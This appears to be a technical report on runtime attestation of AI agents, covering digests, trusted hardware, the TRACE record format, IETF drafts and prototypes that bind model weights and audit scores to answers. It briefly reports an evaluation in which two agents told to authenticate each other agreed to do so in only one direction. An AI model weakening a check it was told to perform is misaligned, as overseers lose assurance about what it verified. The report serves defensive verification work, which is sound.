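# Runtime Attestation of an AI Agent's Model, Capabilities and Memory in the User Interface

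## What attestation is and what it could say about an AI agent

Runtime attestation is signed evidence about the software and data a machine is running now, which someone elsewhere can check. Engineers developed the method for ordinary computers and phones. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a bank's server that refuses to deal with any machine that cannot show it is in a good state. The same method could apply to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web search or email.

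An assistant app may tell a user that a named model is answering, that it can search the web and send email, and that it remembers past chats. The user can't see any of this directly. These statements come from the company that runs the service, and they would look the same if the company had switched to a cheaper model. Evidence for the model's name would have to show which model weights produced the answer. Evidence for the tools would have to show which functions the surrounding program could call, and with whose permissions. Memory is harder to verify because the evidence would have to cover both the stored notes and the part of them that reached the model for that answer.

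### The parts of an agent

The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They are stored in large files that stay the same until the developer trains a new version, though an operator may run them at lower numerical precision to save money, which can change the answers. The system prompt is text the operator places before the user's messages to set the agent's role and limits. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as a search engine or a mail account. Memory consists of notes, a user profile and past conversations, kept in a database outside the weights. An ordinary program connects these parts by selecting which stored notes to include, assembling the text that goes into the model, and running the tool calls the model produces.

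*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model from the configured agent, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated. Two services with the same weights run the same model in this sense, even if different prompts make them behave differently. The paper places most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent, because an attacker can inject text into a prompt, steal a credential or misuse a tool without changing the weights. Evidence about the weights alone would support the model's name but nothing else on the user's screen.

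A cryptographic identity credential does not show what an agent is running either. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated attacks on a federation of organisations whose agents send each other requests. When they swapped an agent's model, its key and certificate stayed valid and the swap passed every identity check. Comparing the running model with an approved one raised the share of attempts stopped from 0% to 100%. When they rewrote the system prompt, the models' own refusals stopped 27% of attempts, and checking the prompt stopped all of them. These checks were simple comparisons inside a single process, without protected hardware, so the results do not show how a remote user could verify an agent's model or prompt.

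### Digests, signatures and protected hardware

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short, fixed-length string called a digest, which changes if the data changes. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest under a sound modern hash function, so a few dozen bytes can identify an enormous weights file. The digest doesn't describe the file, so a checker still has to learn from another source which model the digest belongs to.

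A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator who keeps a signed log of everything an agent does. Even if the operator has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the log can be complete and correctly signed, because the same software writes the entries and holds the key. An old signature also stays valid, so an operator could reuse outdated evidence. To prevent this, the checker sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and requires it back inside the signed evidence.

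Designers use hardware to keep the signing key out of the operator's reach. The argument for hardware is that whoever controls one layer of a computer can subvert the layers above it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it by three assurances: unauthorised parties cannot read the data in use, alter that data, or alter the running code. Those parties include the operating system, the administrators and anyone with physical access. Many TEEs can also sign statements about what they loaded, although the consortium's definition does not require this. The consortium's threat model excludes invasive laboratory attacks on a chip and tampering during manufacture.

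A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a simpler component that stores digests and signs them. Another component has to supply the digests, and the TPM by itself cannot guarantee that they are correct.

A measurement is a hash of loaded software or data that the hardware records and reports. Measuring proceeds in stages, and each stage hashes the next before that one starts, because a corrupted program could otherwise falsify its own record. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the program that starts the machine, that program hashes the core of the operating system, and the operating system could then hash an application.

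AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, which documents a protected environment in Amazon's cloud, lists six measurements. They cover the image file, the kernel and start-up code, the application, the host machine's access role, the host's identity number, and the certificate that signed the image. An environment in debug mode reports only zeros, so a checker cannot use its evidence. None of the six measures a model's weights separately. Weights packed into the application would change its digest, but weights downloaded after start-up would not be reflected in the evidence unless the program hashes them and adds the result. Sokolov calls this step an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today.

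A measurement is of little use until someone compares it with a reference value, the digest a checker expects to see. Amazon's build tool prints the expected digests of the image, kernel and application when a developer builds the file. It is less clear who should publish them. In *Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?*, Scott considers an organisation that runs the file-sharing program Nextcloud on Amazon's servers. The program's developer, the organisation, or a company that repackages the program with plug-ins could publish the digest, but a repackaged version may have a different one. An agent has at least one more possible publisher, because the company that trained the model is often not the one that wrote the prompt and chose the tools.

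With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so a reviewer can read the source, build it, and confirm that the published digest matches. Model weights come from training rather than a compiler, so relying on their reference value normally means trusting the developer's claim that a digest belongs to a named model. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) suggests that reviewers of a frequently retrained model could certify its architecture instead of its weights. That would be practical, but it would not show which version of the model is answering.

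A transparency log is a public record that anyone can check to confirm that entries are only added, never changed or removed. If every accepted digest has to appear in the log, an operator who prepares a special build for one user leaves a public trace. Browsers already use such logs for website certificates. Makers of protected hardware differ in how much they disclose. According to the same framework, Intel publishes the source of the modules for one of its TEEs, with reproducible builds and extensive documentation, while AMD's published firmware lacks even basic documentation. None of these measures finds faults automatically, and attestation will confirm that a program is running even if it contains a backdoor.

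### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334 divides attestation among several roles. The attester is the machine under examination. Within it, an attesting environment collects measurements of a target environment, and the two need to be isolated from each other so that the target cannot forge its own report. The verifier checks the attester's evidence and issues a verdict. It needs reference values, a policy, and an endorsement, which is a statement, typically from the manufacturer, that the hardware can measure and sign securely. The relying party acts on the verdict. For an agent, the attester is the server that runs it, and the relying party is the user's app and, through the app, the user.

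The verdict can reach the app by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to whoever asks. The server can reuse the result, so the app has to check how old it is. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the app, which either forwards it to a verifier it trusts or verifies it itself. One organisation may hold several roles. If the operator also runs the verifier and publishes the reference values, a user who accepts the verdict is still largely trusting the operator.

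*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025), published as RFC 9711, defines a token format that can carry either evidence or a verdict. A token is a protected list of claims, each with a name and a value. The simplest example has five: a nonce, a serial number, a manufacturer's number, the software name "Acme IoT OS" and the version 3.1.4. The standard has separate claims for the software maker's description of the software ("manifests") and for what processes on the device recorded ("measurements"). Another claim gives the result of comparing measurements with reference values as success, failure, not run or absent. An interface with only a green and a red icon would have to show "not run" and "absent" with one of those two.

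The standard defines no claims specifically for a model's weights, system prompt or memory, although its format accepts new claims and digests of any measurable subsystem. It also guarantees no level of security, so a valid token may come from a tamper-resistant chip or from ordinary software with simple defences. Lundblade and colleagues leave the receiver to find out how the maker implemented the token and which checks the verifier performed.

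### One request, step by step

After a user types a question, but before sending it, the app generates a fresh nonce, n, and sends that to the server. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* explains that without a nonce, an impersonator could reuse an old document. RFC 9711 specifies at least 64 bits of randomness, so that nobody can guess the nonce and prepare an answer in advance. At this step the user has to trust the app and the device it runs on. If the operator wrote the app, the user is relying on the operator's own code to check the operator.

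On the server, the protected program creates a pair of keys for this session and passes the public one, k, to the signing hardware along with n. The hardware returns a signature over the measurements m, the nonce n and the key k. AWS's attestation document contains the measurements, a timestamp and the signing key's certificate, with optional fields for the public key and the nonce. The user has to trust the chip's maker, the factory process that installed the signing key, and the measured program, which must keep its private session key secret. Anyone who extracts the signing key can forge evidence for any software. On AWS, Amazon's own hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, issues the document, so the user has to trust the cloud provider as well.

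The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to a manufacturer's key it accepts, that the nonce is the one the app sent, and that m matches the reference values. The user depends on the verifier's independence, on whoever published those values, and on whoever reviewed the code behind them. Sokolov tested this logic with a software imitation of a TPM. A good state with a fresh nonce passed. The check rejected a changed model digest, an old signature presented with a new nonce, and a forged record of the agent's action paired with a genuine signature. The trial used a stand-in digest instead of the hash of a real weights file, so the result supports the protocol's logic but doesn't measure the strength of real hardware.

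If the verdict is positive, the app uses k to open an encrypted channel, which binds the conversation to the program that produced the evidence. Without this binding, a dishonest server could forward the nonce to an approved machine, pass along that machine's evidence, and then answer the user's question with a different program. The user relies on the design of the channel protocol for this protection, and researchers have found designs in which the binding fails.

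Finally, the app draws an indicator. Scott compares it to the lock icon in a browser's toolbar and proposes that it signal integrity, meaning that the expected code is running, rather than confidentiality, which hardware protects less reliably. The user has to trust the app to translate the verdict correctly. The user must also decide whether to trust the system itself, and the icon can at most inform that decision. Birkholz and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a quality of a system and trust as a choice that someone makes about it.

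The icon may not reflect the machine's current state. The nonce proves that the hardware signed after the app sent it, but the signed measurements may date from when the machine started, and the machine's state can change just after the signature. One response is to attest every answer separately. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a measured program wraps the agent, takes the user's input x and the response r, and has the hardware sign Hash(x, r) together with the program's measurement. A user who has the input, the response and the signed evidence can confirm that the answer came through the measured wrapper. The wrapper applies a public safety filter, or guardrail, while the developer's agent stays private inside it, so the evidence shows that the filter ran but not which model wrote the answer.

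### Declared, measured, inferred, self-reported

The sentence "model X is answering" can rest on four quite different foundations, and on a screen they may look identical.

A declaration is anything the operator or developer states, such as a label in the app, a list of tools or a signed log. Record formats such as TRACE give operators a standard way to make these statements. Otsuka and colleagues put model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and test results, in the same category because a card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. A signature shows who made a declaration and whether it was changed later, which helps a user hold someone to account, but it doesn't make the declaration true. Sokolov compares the operator's log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and hardware evidence to a flight recorder that another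 party built and sealed.

A hardware measurement covers only the bytes that some stage hashed. A signed declaration is easy to mistake for a measurement. The attestation document in Amazon's cloud has a field for data that the program supplies, and the signature covers this field too. If the program copies the text "model X" into it from a settings file, the hardware has signed a declaration. If the measured code hashes the weights as it loads them and writes the digest there, the field is evidence about the model, provided that someone has read that code.

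Inferring which model ran from its outputs needs no special hardware on the server. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes TEEs as unavailable in most current services that sell access to language models, and proposes instead running the declared model again on the recorded inputs and comparing the results. This gives only probabilistic evidence, because models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs of the same model can differ. Sokolov explains that fixing the random numbers does not fully remove these differences, because parallel processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. A mathematical proof that the declared computation produced the output would require neither a rerun nor special hardware, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* ranks it as the strongest guarantee that software alone can give.

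The model's own statement is the weakest of the four. The output "I am model X" is text shaped by the model's training data and system prompt, and the operator can write any name into that prompt. The model has no built-in way to hash its own weights. Researchers have tested how models reply when asked which model they are, but even a correct reply would not verify which model is running.

The same weakness appears when a model controls the checking. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe an evaluation in which two agents were told to authenticate each other but agreed to do so in only one direction. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that the checks belong in ordinary deterministic code outside the model.

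The four foundations support the three statements on the user's screen to different degrees:

| Basis | "Model X is answering" | "It can search and send email" | "It remembers past chats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | Label or model card | Published list of tools | Memory page in the settings |
| Hardware measurement | Digest of the weights, if the loader takes one | Digest of a tool set that stays fixed after start-up | Digest of the store at one moment |
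| Inference from outputs | Comparison with a known copy | Tools seen in use; unseen ones may exist | Recall of earlier chats; unrecalled notes may exist |
| Model's own statement | Generated text | Generated text | Generated text |

Memory fits the method least well because a user's stored notes change with every conversation. Nobody can publish a reference value for them in advance, the way a developer can publish a program's digest before anyone runs it.

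### What an agent may do and what it has shown it can do

"Capabilities" has two senses in this field. Granted capabilities are the tools and permissions an agent has, such as permission to read a calendar or send mail. Tested capabilities are what an evaluator found a model able or unlikely to do under stated conditions. For example, an evaluator might find that a model rarely obeyed instructions hidden in web pages. An indicator labeled "capabilities verified" could refer to either sense.

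Granted capabilities are better suited to measurement, provided the set of tools is fixed when the agent starts. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest doing this and including the set in the initial measurement, so that a user could confirm that the listed tools are unaltered and that the session offers no others. They present this as a speculative extension, not a deployed solution. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* points out that without some such restriction, an agent inside a TEE can still silently acquire new tools. Permissions raise a separate difficulty because outside services control many of them. A digest of the agent's mail function, for example, does not show how much of the mailbox the mail provider lets the agent access.

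Even a complete and accurate list doesn't rule out risks from combining the components on it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an agent that leaks data by combining individually legitimate components. An agent could do this with one tool that reads files and another that sends messages.

A test result records what happened when an evaluator ran a particular model with a particular prompt and set of tools. To connect that result to a running agent, the evaluator would have to sign it together with a digest of what was tested, and the verifier would have to find the same digest in fresh evidence. RFC 9711 has a roughly similar field, in which a verifier can point to a device's formal certification, but the certifications it names cover the security of devices and software, not the behaviour of models.

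It is harder to establish what a match would imply. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that when a program's every step follows from its code, evidence about the code is also evidence about its behaviour. A language model's actions, however, depend on inputs that nobody can list beforehand. A matching digest would show that the tested weights are in use, but the user would still have to judge whether a test with one prompt, one set of tools and an empty memory is good evidence about an agent that now has a different prompt, more tools and a year of stored conversations.

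## What the published record formats let an operator state

A record format specifies which facts about an agent can be recorded, what the fields are called, and who signs the record. In 2026, companies and individual engineers published several such formats for AI agents. These formats show what an operator could state, but they don't show what any operator has established.

Agents already exchange simpler declarations under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for delegating work to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills and how to reach it. According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), these cards are for finding agents and routing work to them, and nothing in the chain of delegation detects an agent that declares one capability and uses another. Red Hat therefore built a framework that tests agents and analyses traces of their live runs.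 The newer formats add signatures to the declaration and, in some cases, hardware evidence.

### TRACE and its current version

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing products, developed TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. TRACE came out at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco on 23 June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would govern it independently of any vendor. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* reports that the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work and that TRACE had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so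 that figure does not show how many operators issue TRACE records, or whether any do so in production.

Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, calls TRACE an open standard, but in June AgenTrust's *TRACE* gave its status as "Draft v0.1" and warned of breaking changes before version 1.0. The newest version label, v0.2, appears in the October 2026 documentation of TRACE's reference implementation, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*. The June release of *cMCP* wrote v0.1 into its records. The web domain inside the label also changed, so a verifier built in June to match the label exactly would reject an October record.

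The format has also listed hardware as supported before the software supported it. In June AgenTrust listed Nvidia's H100 chip and OPAQUE's own runtime as supported platforms, but that month's release of cMCP had only a placeholder for the OPAQUE runtime, and in October the documentation still described Nvidia support as planned. Support for AMD and Intel processors is further along. Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, reports in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that by July the project had tested its verifiers for both against genuine hardware evidence, but had not yet tested its TPM verifier this way.

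### What each field rests on

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting agents to tools, and cMCP is a gateway between them. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which checks it against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or redacts part of it. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record of what happened. It can do all this inside a TEE, in which case the measured program is the gateway, and the agent and its model may be running elsewhere.

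AgenTrust's example record describes a payments agent. It begins with the format label, the time of issue and the agent's name, which the operator chooses. The time of issue, given as a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025. That is a year before the date in the record's log entry and three months before the date in the model's version number, so someone evidently wrote the example by hand.

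The runtime block names the platform, AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts a whole virtual machine and shields it from the host. It also gives a digest that the chip computes over the virtual machine's initial contents, the only value in the record that hardware measures directly. How much the digest covers depends on how the operator built the machine's image. If the gateway is on a disk that the machine reads later, someone can change the gateway without changing the digest, unless the start-up code also hashes the disk. The block ends with an AMD web address that leads to certificates for the chips' signing keys. A verifier can use these to confirm that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, but they do not include a reference value for the software.

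The policy block contains a digest of the rules for tool calls. On AMD and Intel hardware, the gateway hashes these rules together with its own installed code and configuration. It puts the result in the hardware report's field for software-supplied data, which is similar to a field in Amazon's attestation document. A verifier can rely on this value only if the chip's own measurement covers the gateway. The June documentation said this step happens before any code runs, which cannot be literally true because the gateway must run to compute the hash. The October version says it happens before the gateway serves its first tool call.

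A digest of the rules does not show that the gateway enforced them. In cMCP's default mode, the gateway blocks forbidden calls. In advisory mode, it logs the violation but lets the call through, and in silent mode, it lets the call through without logging it. An app that displayed "policy verified" based only on the digest would do so in all three modes.

The tool transcript in the example contains a digest and a count of three calls. More recent cMCP records also list each call's tool, data class and outcome. All of this is the gateway's report of traffic that passed through it. Siddique explains that a record covers which tools the agent called, what the policy decided about each call and which rules were loaded, but not yet the server that carries out the request. A call that bypasses the gateway would leave no entry, and AgenTrust describes its sandbox for confining agents as experimental.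 The transcript lists the tools an agent used, which may be fewer than those it had. The gateway's catalogue of approved tools is closer to a list of granted capabilities, and AgenTrust's checking program can compare a digest of that catalogue with an expected value.

Other fields depend on outside parties. The build provenance field names the service that compiled the software and gives a level on SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was built. In July Siddique listed build provenance for cMCP itself as future work, so the format had this field before the reference implementation could fill it. The appraisal field contains a verifier's verdict, "affirming" in the example, with the verifier's address and policy. The example verdict is not separately signed, so someone who trusts the verifier but not the gateway would have to ask the verifier or repeat the check. The transparency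 field points to an entry in a public log. Siddique said the work to anchor records in such a log was still under way.

The last field is the public half of the key that signs the record. When cMCP runs in a TEE, the private half never leaves the TEE. But cMCP can also run in software mode on any computer, where it signs records without hardware evidence.

| TRACE field | Value in the example | Source of assurance |
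|---|---|---|
| Time of issue | A count of seconds | Software reports it |
| Subject | Name of a payments agent | Operator asserts it |
| Model | Provider, name, version, weights digest | Operator asserts it, unless a measured loader hashes the weights |
| Runtime measurement | SHA-384 digest | Hardware measures it |
| Policy digest | SHA-256 digest | Software computes it and hardware signs it |
| Enforcement mode | "enforce" | Software reports it from its configuration |
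| Data class | "confidential" | Operator asserts it |
| Tool transcript | Digest and three calls | Software reports it |
| Build provenance | SLSA level 2 | Build service reports it |
| Appraisal | "affirming" | Verifier decides it |
| Log entry | Web address | Log's operator confirms it |

This table assumes a gateway in a TEE. In software mode no row has hardware behind it.

Timing limits what a user could do with such a record. The example contains no nonce, and cMCP accepts hardware evidence for 24 hours by default. An operator can configure cMCP to issue a record for each call, but by default it issues one at the end of each session, so a user's app would receive the evidence only after the agent had sent the email or made the payment.

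### A weights digest for a model behind an API

The model block in AgenTrust's example names Anthropic as the provider and "claude-sonnet-4-6" as the model, and gives a SHA-256 digest of the weights. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, and a company that builds a payments agent on Claude normally sends its prompts to a remote service through an API.

Such an operator could not fill the field with a measured value, because a program has to read a file to hash it and the weights never reach the operator's machine. The gateway hashes its own code, rules and configuration, none of which contain the weights. The operator could copy a digest that Anthropic had published, if one existed, or type in any string of the right length. Either way, the gateway's signature would be valid and the hardware evidence about the gateway would be genuine.

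A verifier could catch an invented digest only if it had a reference value from Anthropic. Without one, it could still correctly return "affirming" for the AMD machine and the policy. If an app then displayed "Claude Sonnet 4.6, verified", the user would conclude that the hardware had checked the model, when it had actually checked a program that forwards tool calls.

Even a correct digest from Anthropic would only identify a file. It would not show that this file produced the user's answer, because the operator might have sent the request to a cheaper model. To show that, Anthropic would have to run the model in a TEE, use measured code to hash the weights as it loads them, and return evidence tied to that answer. The operator could then pass on Anthropic's evidence alongside its own.

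An operator that downloads an open-weight model is in a better position because it has the file. But OPAQUE, quoted by Poireault, points out that holding the weights and controlling the infrastructure "does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified". The operator would also need a model server inside the TEE that hashes the weights when it loads them. cMCP doesn't do this because it is a gateway for tool calls.

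Under a Weight Custody Manifest, the owner of the weights releases them only to an approved runtime. One way to enforce this is to keep the weights encrypted and hand over the key only after a verifier has accepted the receiving machine's evidence. If a developer of closed models licensed them on these terms, the weights would be on a machine that an operator's record can describe, and measured code there could hash them. This mainly benefits the developer, who gains some assurance that the machine receiving the weights will not leak them. The user would still need evidence of which weights produced the answer, since an approved runtime might hold several models.

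### Proposals at the IETF

Several engineers have submitted similar ideas to the IETF as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires after six months unless a newer one replaces it. None of the drafts below is an IETF standard.

Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes new claims for the RFC 9711 token format, which has no claims for AI models. The February version, which expired on 27 August, includes an identifier for the model, a hash of its weights and architecture, an identifier for the training data, a digest of the policy on inputs, a data-retention period, a list of capabilities and a list of the addresses an agent may call. An agent that uses several models gets a nested token for each. Messous also wants a trusted parent, such as the TEE's own software, to report the model's hash so that the agent does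 not vouch for itself.

The hash would cover the model file, not the weights loaded into working memory. This makes it reproducible, but a server could load the approved file, round the weights to a lower precision, and still report the approved hash. The capabilities claim is weaker because it is a list of phrases such as "slice-optimization", a telecoms function, and its definition does not require any software to restrict the agent to the listed capabilities. Messous leaves evidence about prompts and tools to possible future work.

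For proprietary weights behind a cloud API, Messous recommends including a model identifier that the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider. This suits the Claude case better than TRACE's example, which depends on a number that the operator cannot measure. But the endorsement alone would confirm only that the provider recognises a model of that name, not that the operator sent this user's request to that model.

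*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the provider sign its answers. The draft, which expired on 2 October, describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any lower-precision version, the deployment and each answer. Every record contains a hash of the one before it. The record for a lower-precision version lists hashes and rounding errors for each layer, so a checker could tell a compressed model from the original. The signature on an answer covers a hash of the output, a hash of the prompt, the model's name, a hash of its weights, a timestamp and a nonce. According to the draft, no production system signed answers this way in March 2026.

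If Anthropic adopted this scheme, an operator could no longer pass off another company's model as Claude, because the operator could not forge Anthropic's signature. The user's app would need the exact prompt and the unedited output to check the hashes, but an agent's operator usually adds instructions and stored notes to the prompt that the user never sees.

The scheme is less effective against the provider itself. Sharif lists silent replacement with a cheaper model among the threats, but the provider controls every key in the chain and could sign the cheaper model's answers with the expected weights hash. Hardware evidence could prevent this if it covered both the program that loads the weights and the key that signs the answers. Sharif's deployment record can include a hardware quote, which is a signed report from the chip, but the nine steps for verifying the whole chain don't include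 checking it. A consumer who checks a single answer may also skip comparing the weights hash with known models. Someone who followed the procedure exactly would therefore have only the provider's signed claim about which model it ran, though the provider could not later deny making that claim.

The format in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers an agent's actions, recorded as messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. The recorder can sign these records and submit them to a transparency log. A signed transcript has the same weakness as the operator's log that Sokolov describes. The format can also go inside attestation evidence, in which case measured software could do the recording.

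*AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a less closely related draft, is part of a proposed protocol for registering and identifying agents. It has a field for how someone verified an agent's identity, which would be useful in an interface. One permitted value is "org-asserted", for an identity that rests on the organisation's word. TRACE's example has no such marking, so the measured digest of the runtime and the asserted digest of the model look equally reliable. *AGTP-TRUST* also has a trust score from 0 to 1, but an app that showed only the score would hide whether an identity was org-asserted.

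### What the formats leave out

These formats focus most on model identity, followed by granted capabilities. Neither TRACE's example nor the claims that Messous and Sharif propose include the result of a capability test. An operator could use a separate document to link to a test report, but a verifier would have no standard way to confirm that the report concerns the agent now running. Researchers have prototyped capability-bound certificates, which tie an agent's credential to its tools.

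These formats include almost nothing about an agent's memory. The closest claim is Messous's retention period, with values such as "none", "session" and "24h". From it, a user could learn how long the operator promises to keep data, but not which notes the agent holds or which of them shaped an answer. A conversation record could include the messages of one session and still omit a profile that the agent had built up over a year. Some research designs compute digests of the memory store, but these formats have no field for such a digest.

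The formats also don't specify what a person should see. AgenTrust describes the TRACE record as proof for an auditor, regulator or other verifier. Sharif puts the signature in the headers of a web response, where software can read it but users never look. An app's designer would have to decide how to show a record in which the runtime matches, the policy was only advisory and the model's name is the operator's own claim.

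| Format | Model identity | Granted capabilities | Tested capabilities | Memory state | Display to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE (AgenTrust) | Name, version, weights digest | Digest of the rules; record of calls made | No field in the example | No field in the example | No field in the example |
| Agent claims (Messous) | Identifier, file hash, architecture digest | Lists of functions and permitted addresses | No claim | Retention period only | No claim |
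| Model lifecycle (Sharif) | Weights hash, precision, signature on each answer | None | None | None | Headers for software only |
| Conversation records (Birkholz and colleagues) | Not among the listed contents | Tools used, not tools available | Not among the listed contents | Messages, not stored notes | Not among the listed contents |

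## Prototypes that tie weights, tools and test results to a running agent

Several research groups have gone beyond the record formats and built prototypes that try to check the operator's claims instead of relying on the operator's word. Some put the weights, or a whole safety test, inside protected hardware. Others compare an agent's tools with an approved list, send the agent a fresh test question, or have an outside party witness its traffic with a model provider.

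### A safety test inside protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model when the provider will not give its weights to the auditor and the auditor will not give its test questions to the provider, who could train the model on them. Both sides send this material to a TEE, which runs the test and signs the result.

In each of the design's three protocols, the provider checks the TEE's evidence and then encrypts the model with the attested public key, so that only the measured program can read it.

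The preparation protocol is optional. Some TEEs have too little memory for a large model, so the measured program can quantize it by rounding the weights to a lower precision. The program hashes the original model M and the smaller version M_q, has the hardware sign both digests, and publishes the signed pair in a transparency log. Anyone can then confirm that M_q came from M.

In the audit protocol, the provider uploads M_q and the auditor uploads its test code and data, all encrypted. The measured program runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which neither the auditor's code nor the model can tamper with the measurements. It then publishes the overall result, R, with an attestation. Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds R to the digests of the model and the test, but the signing step in their pseudocode takes in the two digests and leaves out R. A developer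 who copied the pseudocode literally would publish a score that no signature protects.

The inference protocol brings the result to a user. Before any user connects, a new TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own evidence. The provider loads the model, and the measured program hashes it and shuts down if the digest does not match those attestations. The user checks the evidence, sends an encrypted prompt p, and receives the answer x with a signature over four items joined together:

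H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

H(M) is the model's digest and R is the audit score. The signature covers the prompt and answer, so nobody can attach it to a different exchange. A user who gets a harmful reply can show the signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The protocol suits a chatbot better than an agent. As with Sharif's signed answers, the user can't check p if an agent's operator has added hidden text to it. Each session also starts in a fresh TEE with empty memory. This stops one user's text from leaking to the next user, but an agent would have to fetch its notes from elsewhere every time.

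### What the first test cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a TEE in Amazon's cloud. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, articles to summarise from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat, a few of which try to trick the model into breaking its rules. For comparison, they ran the quantized model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

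| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues costs $5.80 in its enclave, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that figure uses the $2.61 cost of ordinary processors without an enclave.

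Most of the gap comes from using CPUs instead of a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by about 10% and roughly doubled the price, because it needs a larger machine and must leave some of that machine's capacity for the host. At 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, a summary of 38 tokens, the median length in the test, takes about 20 seconds. A provider might accept that delay for an audit, which runs once per model version, but probably not for every answer to every user.

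The enclave made no clear difference to the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about two points in either direction, enough to explain the spread among the three quantized runs. The GPU run scored six to ten points higher on MMLU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its higher precision and different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

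### The same protection on a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production version on suitable GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times. Measured overheads on confidential GPUs are much lower. On recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the protected area can extend from the processor to the GPU, with the link between them encrypted. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that this mode reduced an H100's throughput by 4–8%, and by less as the inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for the newer H200. Its own software, which handles attestation around the model, did not slow inference further.

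Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, identify what causes the performance loss in confidential mode. They ran each workload twice on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and off. When serving MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard serving software and settings, losses reached 30–40%.

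Much of the larger loss comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it crossed an encrypted channel. A common serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds per step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a further slowdown that bundling does not reduce. This slowdown is greatest when the output is short relative to the input. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14% of its throughput with 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens. An agent that reads a web page and then makes a brief tool call is probably closer to this case than a chatbot is.

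Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second with it and 51.6 without it, so 100 gigabytes of weights would take about half a minute to load instead of two seconds. This delay occurs only once if a server keeps one model loaded, but it recurs each time an operator switches models on the same GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which switching was slower in confidential mode.

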